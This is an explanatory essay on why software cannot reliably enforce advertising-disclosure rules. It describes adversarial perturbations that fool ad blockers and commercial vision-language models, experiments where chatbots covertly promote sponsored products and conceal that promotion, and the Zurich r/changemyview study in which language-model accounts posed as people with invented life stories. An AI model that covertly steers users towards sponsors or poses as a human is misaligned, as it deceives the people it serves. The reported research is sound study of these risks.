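The Sentinel-style network was the hardest to attack because nobody controls the whole screenshot, since the publisher controls the page and an outside ad network controls the ads. The researchers made a nearly transparent mask that a publisher could lay over the entire page without blocking clicks. They calculated it from 200 screenshots of news sites and tested it on 20 screenshots from other sites, where it hid every ad from the Sentinel-style network. The mask was a 20-kilobyte file that any publisher could reuse. An ad network that could alter only its own ads on the BBC's sports pages had a slightly lower success rate of 95%.

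Attackers can also make a detector block content that isn't an ad. In one demonstration, a Facebook user posted a picture altered so that the detector classified someone else's ordinary post as an ad and blocked it. This rules out making detectors more sensitive as a remedy, since attackers can exploit false alarms too.

Audio ads can also be altered to evade detection software. AdblockRadio is a program that splits a radio stream into four-second segments, classifies them as speech, music or ads, and turns down the volume when it detects an ad. Tramèr and colleagues used projected gradient descent to add noise to the ads in the program's demonstration podcast, and the program failed to detect them. The noise had about one five-thousandth of the power of the original audio, so listeners would barely have heard it, if at all.

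### Where the argument breaks

Under a recognisability rule, every lawful ad is one that people recognise. For the argument to succeed, a given detector would also have to catch every ad that people recognise, and no recognisability rule affects whether it does. An advertiser can take an ad that both people and the detector recognise and add a perturbation that makes the detector miss it. People still recognise the altered ad, because they respond to it exactly as they did to the original.

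Tramèr and colleagues point out that their attacks break no rule on deceptive advertising, because the perturbation doesn't change how the ad comes across to people. The FTC's test, for instance, concerns the impression that an ad makes on consumers, so an advertiser is legally safer the better it hides the change from them.

The simplest detector in the table, the average hash, shows how the two sets can differ. The program shrinks a picture to a fixed size and calculates the average brightness of its pixels. It then writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for every other pixel. Two pictures match if their strings of 1s and 0s differ in only a few places.

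A grey picture might have 16 pixels, of which four have a brightness of 60, four have 200 and eight have 131. The average is 130.5, so the eight pixels at 131 all count as bright. Suppose four of those eight then darken by one step, from 131 to 130.

| Pixels | Before | Bit | After | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dark | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Four light | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| Four middling, left alone | 131 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
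| Four middling, darkened | 131 | 1 | 130 | 0 |
| Average | 130.5 | | 130.25 | |

Four of the 16 bits have flipped. If the program tolerates up to three differences, it no longer finds a match, although nobody could see that anything had changed.

The example is contrived, since half its pixels are almost exactly at the average. In most pictures few pixels are, and Tramèr and colleagues describe average hashing as insensitive by design to small changes in brightness. They evaded it instead by adding transparent rows and columns to the edge of the logo, which looked the same on the page. When the program shrank the enlarged picture to its fixed size, the parts of the logo no longer lined up with the stored copy.

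The fourth premise, that software can detect any cue a person can, is therefore ambiguous. For any cue that people notice, someone could probably write software to detect it. But the argument works only if a single detector can catch every version of the cue, including versions an advertiser made after studying that detector. An ad blocker runs on its users' own computers, so an advertiser can download a copy and test ads against it for as long as necessary.

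Storey and colleagues foresaw that publishers might try to obscure their labels. They compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and suggested that it would also make pages harder for people to use, particularly blind people who rely on software to read pages aloud. This is a sensible answer to crude distortion, but it doesn't work against a change that readers cannot see, made to a logo that was already an image. The comparison also makes the ad blocker's position look stronger than it is, as Tramèr and colleagues note, because the designer of a CAPTCHA has to defeat programs they have never seen, whereas a publisher can study the ad blocker.

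### Advertisers who do not comply

The points above concern advertisers who obey the law. Tramèr and colleagues accept that individual advertisers may break the rules on advertising, but assume that publishers and ad networks follow them. So the argument fails even if its second premise holds and advertisers comply, which they often do not.

When Storey and colleagues found that about a fifth of their ads had no disclosure, they expected the share to fall as the industry matured. That may have happened with banner ads, but much advertising has since moved to influencers. In early 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries published the results of a check on 576 influencers. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it, though some of the others presumably disclosed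 it some of the time. The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

The same check found that software would have more than a few standard labels to learn. Of the influencers, 38% did not use the platforms' own labels and wrote something else, such as "collaboration", "partnership" or a thank-you to the brand. A language model could make a fair guess at what this wording means, but a program that looks for one icon or word could not. Storey and colleagues had warned that their method would lose its advantage if every publisher invented its own disclosure.

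Fraudsters have no reason to care about advertising rules, unlike an influencer who forgets a label but is a real person with a reputation to lose. The best evidence on how many fraudsters advertise comes from internal documents of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reported on these documents in late 2025 in a prize-winning series, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, its users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

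A Meta spokesman called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but he would not give a corrected figure. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 and that user reports of such ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Failure to detect the ads was only part of the problem, because the documents show that Meta's software had already flagged much of the fraud. The company banned an advertiser only if the software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Suspected fraudsters below that level could keep advertising, but Meta charged them a higher price, which it says was meant to discourage them. Some threshold is necessary, since any detector makes mistakes and a wrongful ban harms a business, but Meta chose this one while it was earning money from the ads that fell below it. According to a February 2025 document, Meta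 also barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, though Meta says this was not a hard limit.

Most of the scam ads were probably also recognisable as ads. Facebook labels the advertising it sells "Sponsored", including ads that fraudsters buy in the news feed. Such an ad satisfies a recognisability rule in the narrow sense, even though its other claims are false.

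Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters, tested this by placing ads that asked whether people would like a return of 10% a week. More than 20,000 users saw them, and over three dozen sent him inquiries. Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI-generated people and a new opening line, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", but he declined. The people who wrote to him could easily have noticed that they were looking at an advertisement, and they responded anyway.

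Other scams involve no paid advertising and so carry no label. A Meta presentation from December 2024 estimated 22 billion such attempts a day. In one case, somebody took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. A former army officer who had worked with her lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. The posts came from her real account, under her real name, so neither a person nor a program could have told with any confidence from the screen that someone else was typing. This is a problem for the third premise, that people recognise advertising by visible cues.

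Outsiders also have difficulty measuring how much fraud there is. Japanese regulators used to check on Meta by searching its public library of ads. According to Reuters, Meta's staff worked out which searches the regulators were likely to run, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up. An internal document described the aim as making such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta replied that it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true, but it is unclear how many remained under search terms that nobody tried.

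American courts are now considering how much of this is Meta's responsibility. Meta argued in a court filing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). A month later Rhode Island also sued the company, alleging that it profited from scam ads and helped to create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

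### Does the rule still make evasion more expensive?

A defender of perceptual detection can accept most of this and still argue that it makes evasion harder, even if no security measure stops everyone. Before 2017 a publisher could defeat an ad blocker by renaming a piece of code, whereas now it needs someone who understands neural networks. Every ad that has to stay recognisable also gives the detector cues it can use.

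This is partly right, since Facebook's engineers had to keep devising new ways to disguise the code behind one word because they couldn't remove the word. But with ad blockers, most of the work seems to fall on the defender. A publisher can calculate a perturbation once, without time pressure, and use it on thousands of pages. The ad blocker has to classify each page in a moment on an ordinary computer. Its developers can retrain it on the perturbations they discover, but Tramèr and colleagues observe that retraining takes far more work than making a new perturbation. Combining several detectors did not help much either, since some altered logos fooled both SIFT and character recognition, although the researchers had designed them to fool only one.

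The claim is more convincing for a detector that a platform runs on its own servers. An advertiser cannot download that detector and may lose an account with each failed attempt to evade it. Taiwan's experience with Meta suggests that obstacles of this kind can work. The government required platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. It also built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms. The ministry in charge told Reuters that the rate of investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. In Meta's tests, verification alone produced a reduction of up to 29%, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and some of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead. Even so, an identity check does not depend on what an ad looks like, so an advertiser cannot get past it by perturbing the ad.

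The other reply is that detectors will improve. Tramèr and colleagues themselves say that machine learning "might one day achieve human-level perception". Their detectors were small and weak by today's standards, and one network missed 21 of 39 ads even when nobody was attacking it. Vision-language models, which can describe a picture and answer questions about it, are far more capable, and it would be reasonable to hope they are also harder to fool.

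Software can be accurate and still be vulnerable to attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made this point about an earlier generation of models, some of which were better than people at their task until an attacker reduced them to random guessing. It adds that people can also fall for some adversarial examples if they have very little time to look. The argument from recognisability requires that any change too small to affect people also be too small to affect the software. It doesn't require software to be as good as people at spotting ads, which would be a low bar because people often miss them.

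Current models do not meet that requirement. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on commercial models whose inner workings the researchers could not see. They used several open models that convert pictures into lists of features, and searched for a small perturbation δ that would make one picture's features resemble those of a quite different picture. During the search, they kept varying the brightness and colour balance so that δ would not depend on the quirks of any one model. They then asked the commercial models to describe the altered pictures. In the published examples, these pictures still looked very like the originals, but the models described things from the other picture. The attack also consistently did better than earlier methods.

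This is harder than hiding an ad, because the attacker had to make the model identify one particular thing that wasn't there, whereas an advertiser only needs it to give any answer other than "advertisement". But none of these models was used to detect ads, and a platform could give its detector other information, such as the advertiser's history.

Newer models are not clearly safer than older ones. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against its successor, Claude 4.7. Having a model reason before it answers does not solve the problem either. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an older attack on models in reasoning mode, and it succeeded 27.7% of the time against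 GPT-5.4 and 51.1% against Claude Opus 4.6.

Some results are more encouraging. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found closed commercial models harder to fool than open ones, because they differ more from the models an attacker can practise on. This supports the idea that secrecy makes attacks harder. Models also vary widely in how easily they are fooled, and nobody has fully explained why. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on the small open model Granite-Vision at the larger perturbation sizes, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any size.

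The defender's case would look much better if other developers could copy whatever makes Phi resistant. But a low success rate shows only that one attack failed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports a 60.8% success rate on GPT-5.4, 22.5 points higher than the best earlier method achieved on the same model. Anyone who had judged the model's safety by the earlier attacks would have been much too optimistic.

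Researchers in the field are pessimistic about finding a general defence. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that work on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes progress as slow even on small perturbations, which it calls a "toy" problem. Evasion also keeps getting easier, because researchers who discover an attack usually publish it. Tramèr and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both released their code, so an advertiser who wants to hide from a detector does not need to invent a new method.

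## Text that is fully visible but hides who paid for it or who wrote it

An advertiser who perturbs a picture hides the ad from software but not from people, while text can hide an ad from both even when every word is visible. A program can look for a banner's edges, the logo or icon it often has, or its position where ads usually appear on the page. A sentence that recommends a product has none of these features and may not even contain a sales pitch.

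Such text can persuade through selection, emphasis and omission. A chatbot that favours one brand of walking boots can put that brand first and describe it in four lines, with half a line for each rival. It can mention that a rival's soles wear quickly without mentioning that the favoured brand's do too, and it can leave out the cheapest pair. Every statement may be true. A reader would need to know what an impartial answer would have contained to notice anything wrong, and someone asking for advice is unlikely to know that.

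### Two identical recommendations

Suppose two people each ask a chatbot which boots to take on a week's walking in Scotland, and both get this reply: "I'd choose the Fellmark. It copes well with wet ground and needs little breaking in." One chatbot picked the boots (which are imaginary) based on reviews, while the other picked them because Fellmark pays the chatbot's operator for recommendations.

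If a paid reply and an unpaid reply have the same wording, only the paid one is advertising, but nobody can tell them apart by reading them. A detector that uses only the text must classify both replies the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, however powerful it is. The text doesn't show whether someone paid for the reply or whether the payment affected the answer. That information may be in a contract, a billing record or the operator's instructions to the model.

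Recognisability rules cover the paid reply. An operator who obeyed them would add a label, and the two replies would no longer be identical. But if an operator leaves the label off, nothing in the wording shows that the reply was paid for. Storey and colleagues hoped that software would eventually find unlabelled ads by their content, but here even people can't recognise the ad that way.

An obvious objection is that exact coincidences are rare. Paid text tends to be longer and more enthusiastic than unpaid text, and a detector can exploit such differences without any need for certainty. This is correct, and probability theory shows how far it goes. Let π be the share of all recommendations that are paid, and let t be the wording of one of them. The chance that this one is paid is

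P(paid | t) = π · p(t | paid) / [π · p(t | paid) + (1 − π) · p(t | unpaid)]

where p(t | paid) is the probability that a paid recommendation would have exactly this wording. If the wording is equally likely with and without payment, the formula reduces to π, and reading the text has taught the detector nothing. If the wording is more common in paid recommendations, the chance rises above π, but it seldom gets close to certainty when π is small.

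Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are paid, and a detector catches 90% of the paid ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 450 paid recommendations and 475 unpaid ones, so an accusation based on a single flag would be wrong more often than right. But a regulator that wants to know how common paid recommendations are can still use the detector. If it knows both error rates, it can calculate from the 925 flags that 500 of the recommendations were paid. Statistical detection can therefore show that a chatbot's answers lean towards sponsors without showing that any particular answer was an ad.

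Detecting paid recommendations from their wording depends on the operator not trying to evade the detector. A detector's hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between paid and unpaid text. This distance is half the sum, over every possible wording, of the absolute difference between its probability in paid text and its probability in unpaid text. If the distance is 0.2, a detector that catches 60% of paid recommendations must also flag at least 40% of unpaid ones. An operator can reduce the distance by having the model write ten versions of each paid recommendation and sending the one that reads least like an ad.

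A defender of detection could reply that such an ad would also sell less, because the enthusiasm that makes ads easy to detect is also what persuades people. This is plausible, and recent experiments make it possible to check.

### Where chatbots put their ads

Companies now sell advertising in chatbots on a large scale. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for US users of its free plan and low-cost Go plan on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

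Ads in ChatGPT are still much like banners. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, explains that they appear below the answer, each with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline and a picture. OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the ads as clearly labelled and separate from the answer. It adds that they run on different systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's responses, and that by default ChatGPT can't see which ads a user has been shown.

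Anyone can easily check an ad's placement and label. It is harder to check whether the answers are independent of advertisers, because an answer that favoured an advertiser could have the same words as one that didn't. Users have to trust OpenAI or rely on somebody with access to its systems.

SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads*, from a German site about search marketing, reports that the label has changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the ad box to the right of each ad. The site considers "Ad" the more familiar term, which is probably true, but the label is now shorter and no longer in the corner where people start reading.

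In September 2026 OpenAI also began testing ads that take the form of a conversation. A user who clicks on an ad can choose to talk to an agent sponsored by the business and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is labelled and separate from the one the user started. Labelling the whole conversation makes sense because nobody could tell which of the agent's sentences are advertising and which are help.

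Google has gone further in mixing ads with answers. Its AI Mode, a version of Google Search, replies in prose and lists instead of a page of links. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* introduced Highlighted Answers, a format in which an ad can appear as one of the items when AI Mode lists recommendations, such as language apps for a trip. Google's Gemini model writes an explanation of the product, which appears next to the advertiser's own material under the label "Sponsored".

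Google describes this explanation as independent, but it appears only because somebody bought the ad. Gemini writes both the explanation and the unpaid recommendations around it. PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* points out that only the label distinguishes the ad's position from that of an unpaid recommendation.

MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reports reactions to a post by Juozas Kaziukenas, an entrepreneur who asked AI Mode for coffee makers and found a sponsored one in the middle of the list. Debra Aho Williamson, an advertising analyst, was troubled that the text beneath the ad seemed to be written by AI and not by the advertiser. Reed Donaldson, a business development manager at a company that competes for such placements, saw no problem, since ads are everywhere and a relevant one may be just what the user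 needs. This is a fair defence of showing the ad, but it doesn't explain why the ad should look like the unpaid recommendations.

Google later tested ads that looked like ordinary AI Mode prose with ordinary links, under the word "Sponsored". Schwartz (2026), who describes them in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, thought they looked too much like unpaid results but doubted that many people would click on them. Six weeks later Google was testing product listings under a line that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". In *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, Schwartz (2026) said he could not tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products" were paid for. He has written about search engines professionally for years, so an ordinary shopper is unlikely to do better.

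Google is extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that, according to Google, people click on the sponsored listings about as often as on regular product results. Google presents this as a sign that people like the ads, but similar click rates would also be expected if people did not notice which listings were sponsored.

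Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would carry no ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links next to conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not request. Users can verify only the promise about links by looking at the screen.

### What users notice

None of these companies openly sells the wording of its unlabelled answers, so the evidence on that practice comes from experiments. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. It inferred a user's interests from the conversation, chose a relevant product from a list of 6,556 and mentioned it in the answer. The researchers told the 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants first used the chatbot for assigned tasks,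 such as writing a story or planning meals, and then used it as they liked.

About a third of the participants got answers without ads, a third got answers with ads, and a third got answers with ads and a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. The chatbot advertised heavily, mentioning products nearly eight times in an average conversation. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. When the chatbot added a reference to Marvel to one participant's story, the participant didn't think it was trying to promote Marvel, because the reference was relevant.

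About half of the 58 people whose chatbot labelled its ads missed the label, although the paper describes this figure once as the share who did not notice the icon and once as the share who did not notice any ads. At most four people clicked on the label. Several instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, so a disclosure that worked inside the conversation might have reached more people.

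Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, particularly with GPT-4o. When the ads had labels, participants trusted the chatbot less. An operator that cares about its ratings therefore has the same reason as the publishers in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study to prefer an inconspicuous label. The exact percentages are not very reliable because each combination of model and label had only about 30 participants.

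A much larger experiment tested whether covert promotion changes what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

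Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. They measured detection as the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, and gave a score of zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
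| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot promoted certain books without any label, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. So people missed the bias mostly because it never occurred to them that the chatbot was selling something.

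The chatbots relied heavily on emphasis and omission. They used an average of 67 more words to describe sponsored books and were far more likely to attach warnings and reservations to the others. These reservations and perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books were the two techniques most closely associated with a sale. The link may not be causal, because the models chose their own techniques during each conversation. Still, it suggests that someone looking for the ad in the praise of the sponsored book would overlook the more revealing evidence, which is how the chatbot describes the others.

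The labels did little to change people's choices. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the standard errors are consistent with a true effect of up to about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison less reliable than the others. The detection score of 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels, since a participant could see "Sponsored" next to a book without thinking that the chatbot was biased.

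There is some evidence that this happened. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and could change their minds after the researchers explained the experiment. Learning the truth reduced the share who kept their book by about five percentage points among people who had seen labels throughout, and by a similar amount among people who had seen none. The label disclosed that someone had paid to promote the book, but apparently did not make clear that the chatbot's advice was part of the promotion. This fits the distinction in the meta-analysis of sponsored content between recognising an ad and understanding it.

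The experiment partly supports the claim that undetectable ads don't sell. When the chatbot used neutral descriptions, sponsored and unsponsored books were indistinguishable by their wording, much like the identical boots, and promotion had little effect. But a chatbot told to conceal its intentions still led 40.7% of people to a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance, and fewer than one in six of them noticed any bias. An operator can therefore give up some persuasion to make its promotion much harder to notice and still gain substantially. A real operator could also match sponsored products to the user's tastes, whereas Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random.

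### What detectors catch

Software has done far better than people at finding ads in chatbot answers, at least in the laboratory. The Webis research group collected answers from two AI search engines, YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, and had GPT-4 insert ads into some of them. The group then trained sentence transformers, small language models that convert a sentence into numbers representing its meaning, to separate the answers with ads from the rest. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.9, meaning that more than 90% of what the models flagged was an ad and that they found more than 90% of the ads.

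The idea became a competition in 2025 as part of Touché, a series of shared tasks in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. Teams could write ads that were hard to detect, build detectors, or do both. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes an entry with two detectors that used only the text of the answer and achieved F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so a score of 1 means no false alarms and no missed ads.

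The detectors' success doesn't show that software can protect people from ads they don't notice. Unlike the people in the experiments, the detectors had been trained on many labelled examples of ads made in much the same way as the ones in the test. The Webis paper attributes its success to an underlying pattern that generated ads "currently" follow. Operators don't have to keep to that pattern, and an operator with a copy of the detector could discard every answer it flagged.

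In the Webis study, the detector sometimes wrongly flagged ordinary answers from YouChat and Copilot because they reused text from a brand's official website. The words were advertising copy, but as far as anyone knows nobody had paid for them to appear in the answer. This is the problem of the identical recommendations occurring in real data, and more training could not solve it without information from outside the text.

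A developer would also need that information to train a detector on real covert ads. Researchers know which of their own test answers contain ads because they put them there. With a commercial chatbot, only the operator and the advertiser know which answers contain ads, unless the operator has to file its ads in a public repository.

A user who suspects that an answer is biased can ask a different question instead of inspecting the text. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier study of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. The new study tested twelve models, with a hundred trials of each experiment, to find ways an ordinary user could avoid the sponsored recommendation. Asking for a comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words),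 was enough to avoid it.

Asking for a table probably helps because a table makes omission harder. A model writing in paragraphs can recommend the expensive flight and leave out the cheap one, but a table of flights has a column for prices. This works well for flights because prices are easy to compare, but it would help less with choosing a novel or a therapist. The model also still selects what goes into the table, and the user has to think of asking for one, which most of Salvi and colleagues' participants had no reason to do.

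### Text that hides its author

A reader may want to know whether a person wrote a text even if nobody paid for it. A person and a model can both write "Thanks, that's very helpful", and the words don't show which of them did. Longer texts offer more evidence because language models produce recognisable patterns of vocabulary and structure, and a provider can add a watermark to make its text easier to identify. With advertising copy, readers often have only these patterns to rely on, because the EU's duty to label AI-generated text doesn't cover it.

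People can easily mistake a language model for a person in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the actual person 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. How easily participants recognised the model therefore depended on instructions they never saw.

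Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or a model had written each one (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, 2025). Readers who seldom used language models did little better than guessing. But when five frequent users voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI text or otherwise tried to make it seem human. These readers looked for words that models overuse, and for qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

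The two results are compatible. An article contains hundreds of words of continuous prose, while the messages in a five-minute chat are short and informal. The successful readers also had unusual experience and knew they were looking for AI text. A typical person reading a comment has neither advantage. Both studies used models now well out of date, so their exact figures may not hold for current ones.

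The habits these readers relied on may also disappear. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked models to imitate well-known authors. AI detectors flagged 97% of the results when they gave a model only instructions and examples. The detectors flagged 3% when they trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works, because the training had removed most of the clichés and other quirks. This approach cost a median of $81 per author. The recognisable style of AI text seems to come largely from how companies train their chatbots, and anyone with a modest budget can change it.

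### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known case of hidden AI authorship took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts run by language models to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

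Some of the comments included invented biographies. One account was presented as belonging to a male victim of statutory rape, another to a trauma counsellor, and another to a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model used the earlier posts of the person who had started the discussion to estimate their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

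According to the researchers' draft, the accounts earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. The comparison is rough, because many human commenters are not trying very hard to persuade anyone. The draft also noted that no user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the forum bans accusations of bad faith and some users may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Still, the forum's users, who enjoy finding fault with arguments, did not stop the experiment during the four months it ran.

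The researchers defended the deception, saying that people would have behaved differently if they had known they were arguing with a machine, and that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are. They also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. The moderators replied that the users had never agreed to take part, and that researchers had already studied AI persuasion with willing participants. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

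No advertising rule applied to the comments, because the accounts were not selling anything. An "AI-generated" label would have revealed that a machine wrote them, and readers could then have worked out that the counsellor and the victim didn't exist. But no such label would have been needed if a person had made up the same life stories.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, responded in May 2025 by announcing that the site would use outside services to check that its users were human. As with Taiwan's identity checks on advertisers, users cannot evade this check by rewording their comments. However, a verified human can still paste in a chatbot's reply.

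## Content that only machines read

A machine-only channel carries content to software without any person perceiving it. People see only the result, such as a ranking, a recommendation or a purchase. The content may be code inside a web page, a product list that a shop's server sends to a shopping program, or a file that a company uses to train a language model. By contrast, the users of r/changemyview could read every word of the comments that deceived them.

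A recognisability rule has nothing to apply to when only machines read an ad, because no member of the audience perceives it. One could argue that such an ad always breaks the rule, because nobody can identify it, or that it never does, because nobody mistakes it for anything else. The CAP Code's phrase "obviously identifiable" fits the first reading better, and the FTC's "net impression" test fits the second. Neither reading helps much in practice, because the usual remedy is a clearer label, and a label inside the same machine-read content would also be invisible to people.

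### Keywords written for search engines

Courts first dealt with this problem in cases about metatags, pieces of code that describe a web page's contents. Visitors don't see them, but early search engines relied on them to rank pages. Some companies therefore put a competitor's name in their metatags so that people who searched for the competitor would find their sites too.

The leading American case is *Brookfield Communications, Inc. v. West Coast Entertainment Corp*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1999. Brookfield sold a searchable film database called MovieBuff and wanted to stop West Coast, a video rental chain, from using the name in its metatags. The court accepted that hardly anyone would be confused for long, because a search for "MovieBuff" would probably list both companies and West Coast's home page prominently displayed its own name. But some people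 looking for Brookfield's database would settle for the similar one on West Coast's site. The court compared this to a video shop that puts a rival's name on a motorway sign directing drivers to the shop's own exit. The drivers know whose shop they have reached, but many will rent a film there anyway. The court called this "initial interest confusion" and held that trademark law prohibited it.

European law reached metatags by another route, in the Court of Justice's *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology NV v Bert Peelaers, Visys NV* (2013). Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology (BEST) and Visys both made laser sorting machines, and a former BEST employee had helped to found Visys. Visys put the names of BEST's machines in its metatags. In April 2008 a court official confirmed that a search for "Best Laser Sorter" on Google's Belgian site listed Visys second, after BEST.

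The court held that metatags count as "advertising" under the EU's directives on misleading and comparative advertising, which define it as a representation "in any form" that a business makes to promote its goods or services. It reasoned that the metatags changed the search results and so suggested to users that Visys's site was relevant to their search, and that such an indirect representation could influence what people buy. Visys had argued that metatags are not advertising because users never see them and they are aimed at the search engine. The European Commission also thought they were not advertising. The court did not count the mere registration of a web address as advertising, since consumers may never become aware of it.

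Both courts treated the metatags' effect on people as decisive, even though people never see the metatags. This is the most useful part of these cases for anyone who wants to regulate machine-only content. But neither court required the metatags to be recognisable as advertising. In Europe that duty comes from the e-Commerce Directive, which applies to "commercial communications", and the Court of Justice stressed that this directive has a different purpose and its own definition. A metatag can therefore be advertising without having to be identifiable as advertising.

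The European classification has consequences for metatags that use a competitor's name. An ad that compares a company with its competitor must compare relevant and verifiable features, and the law firm Osborne Clarke found it hard to see how a metatag could do that. The firm also wondered whether the ASA might now start ruling on metatags. These consequences do not apply to a hotel that fills its page code with praise of its own breakfasts, because it makes no comparison and uses no one else's trademark.

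American judges have since returned their attention to the screen. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lerner & Rowe PC v. Brown Engstrand & Shely LLC* (2024), one Arizona law firm had paid Google to show its ads to people who searched for a larger rival by name. The ads never mentioned the rival. The court held that confusion depends on what consumers saw and reasonably believed, and that a bold "Ad" next to each result was clear enough. Google had displayed the ads 109,322 times, and in 236 calls to the smaller firm the caller mentioned the rival, which gave a confusion rate of about 0.2%. (Measured against the 7,452 clicks on the ads, it would be 3.2%, which is still low.)

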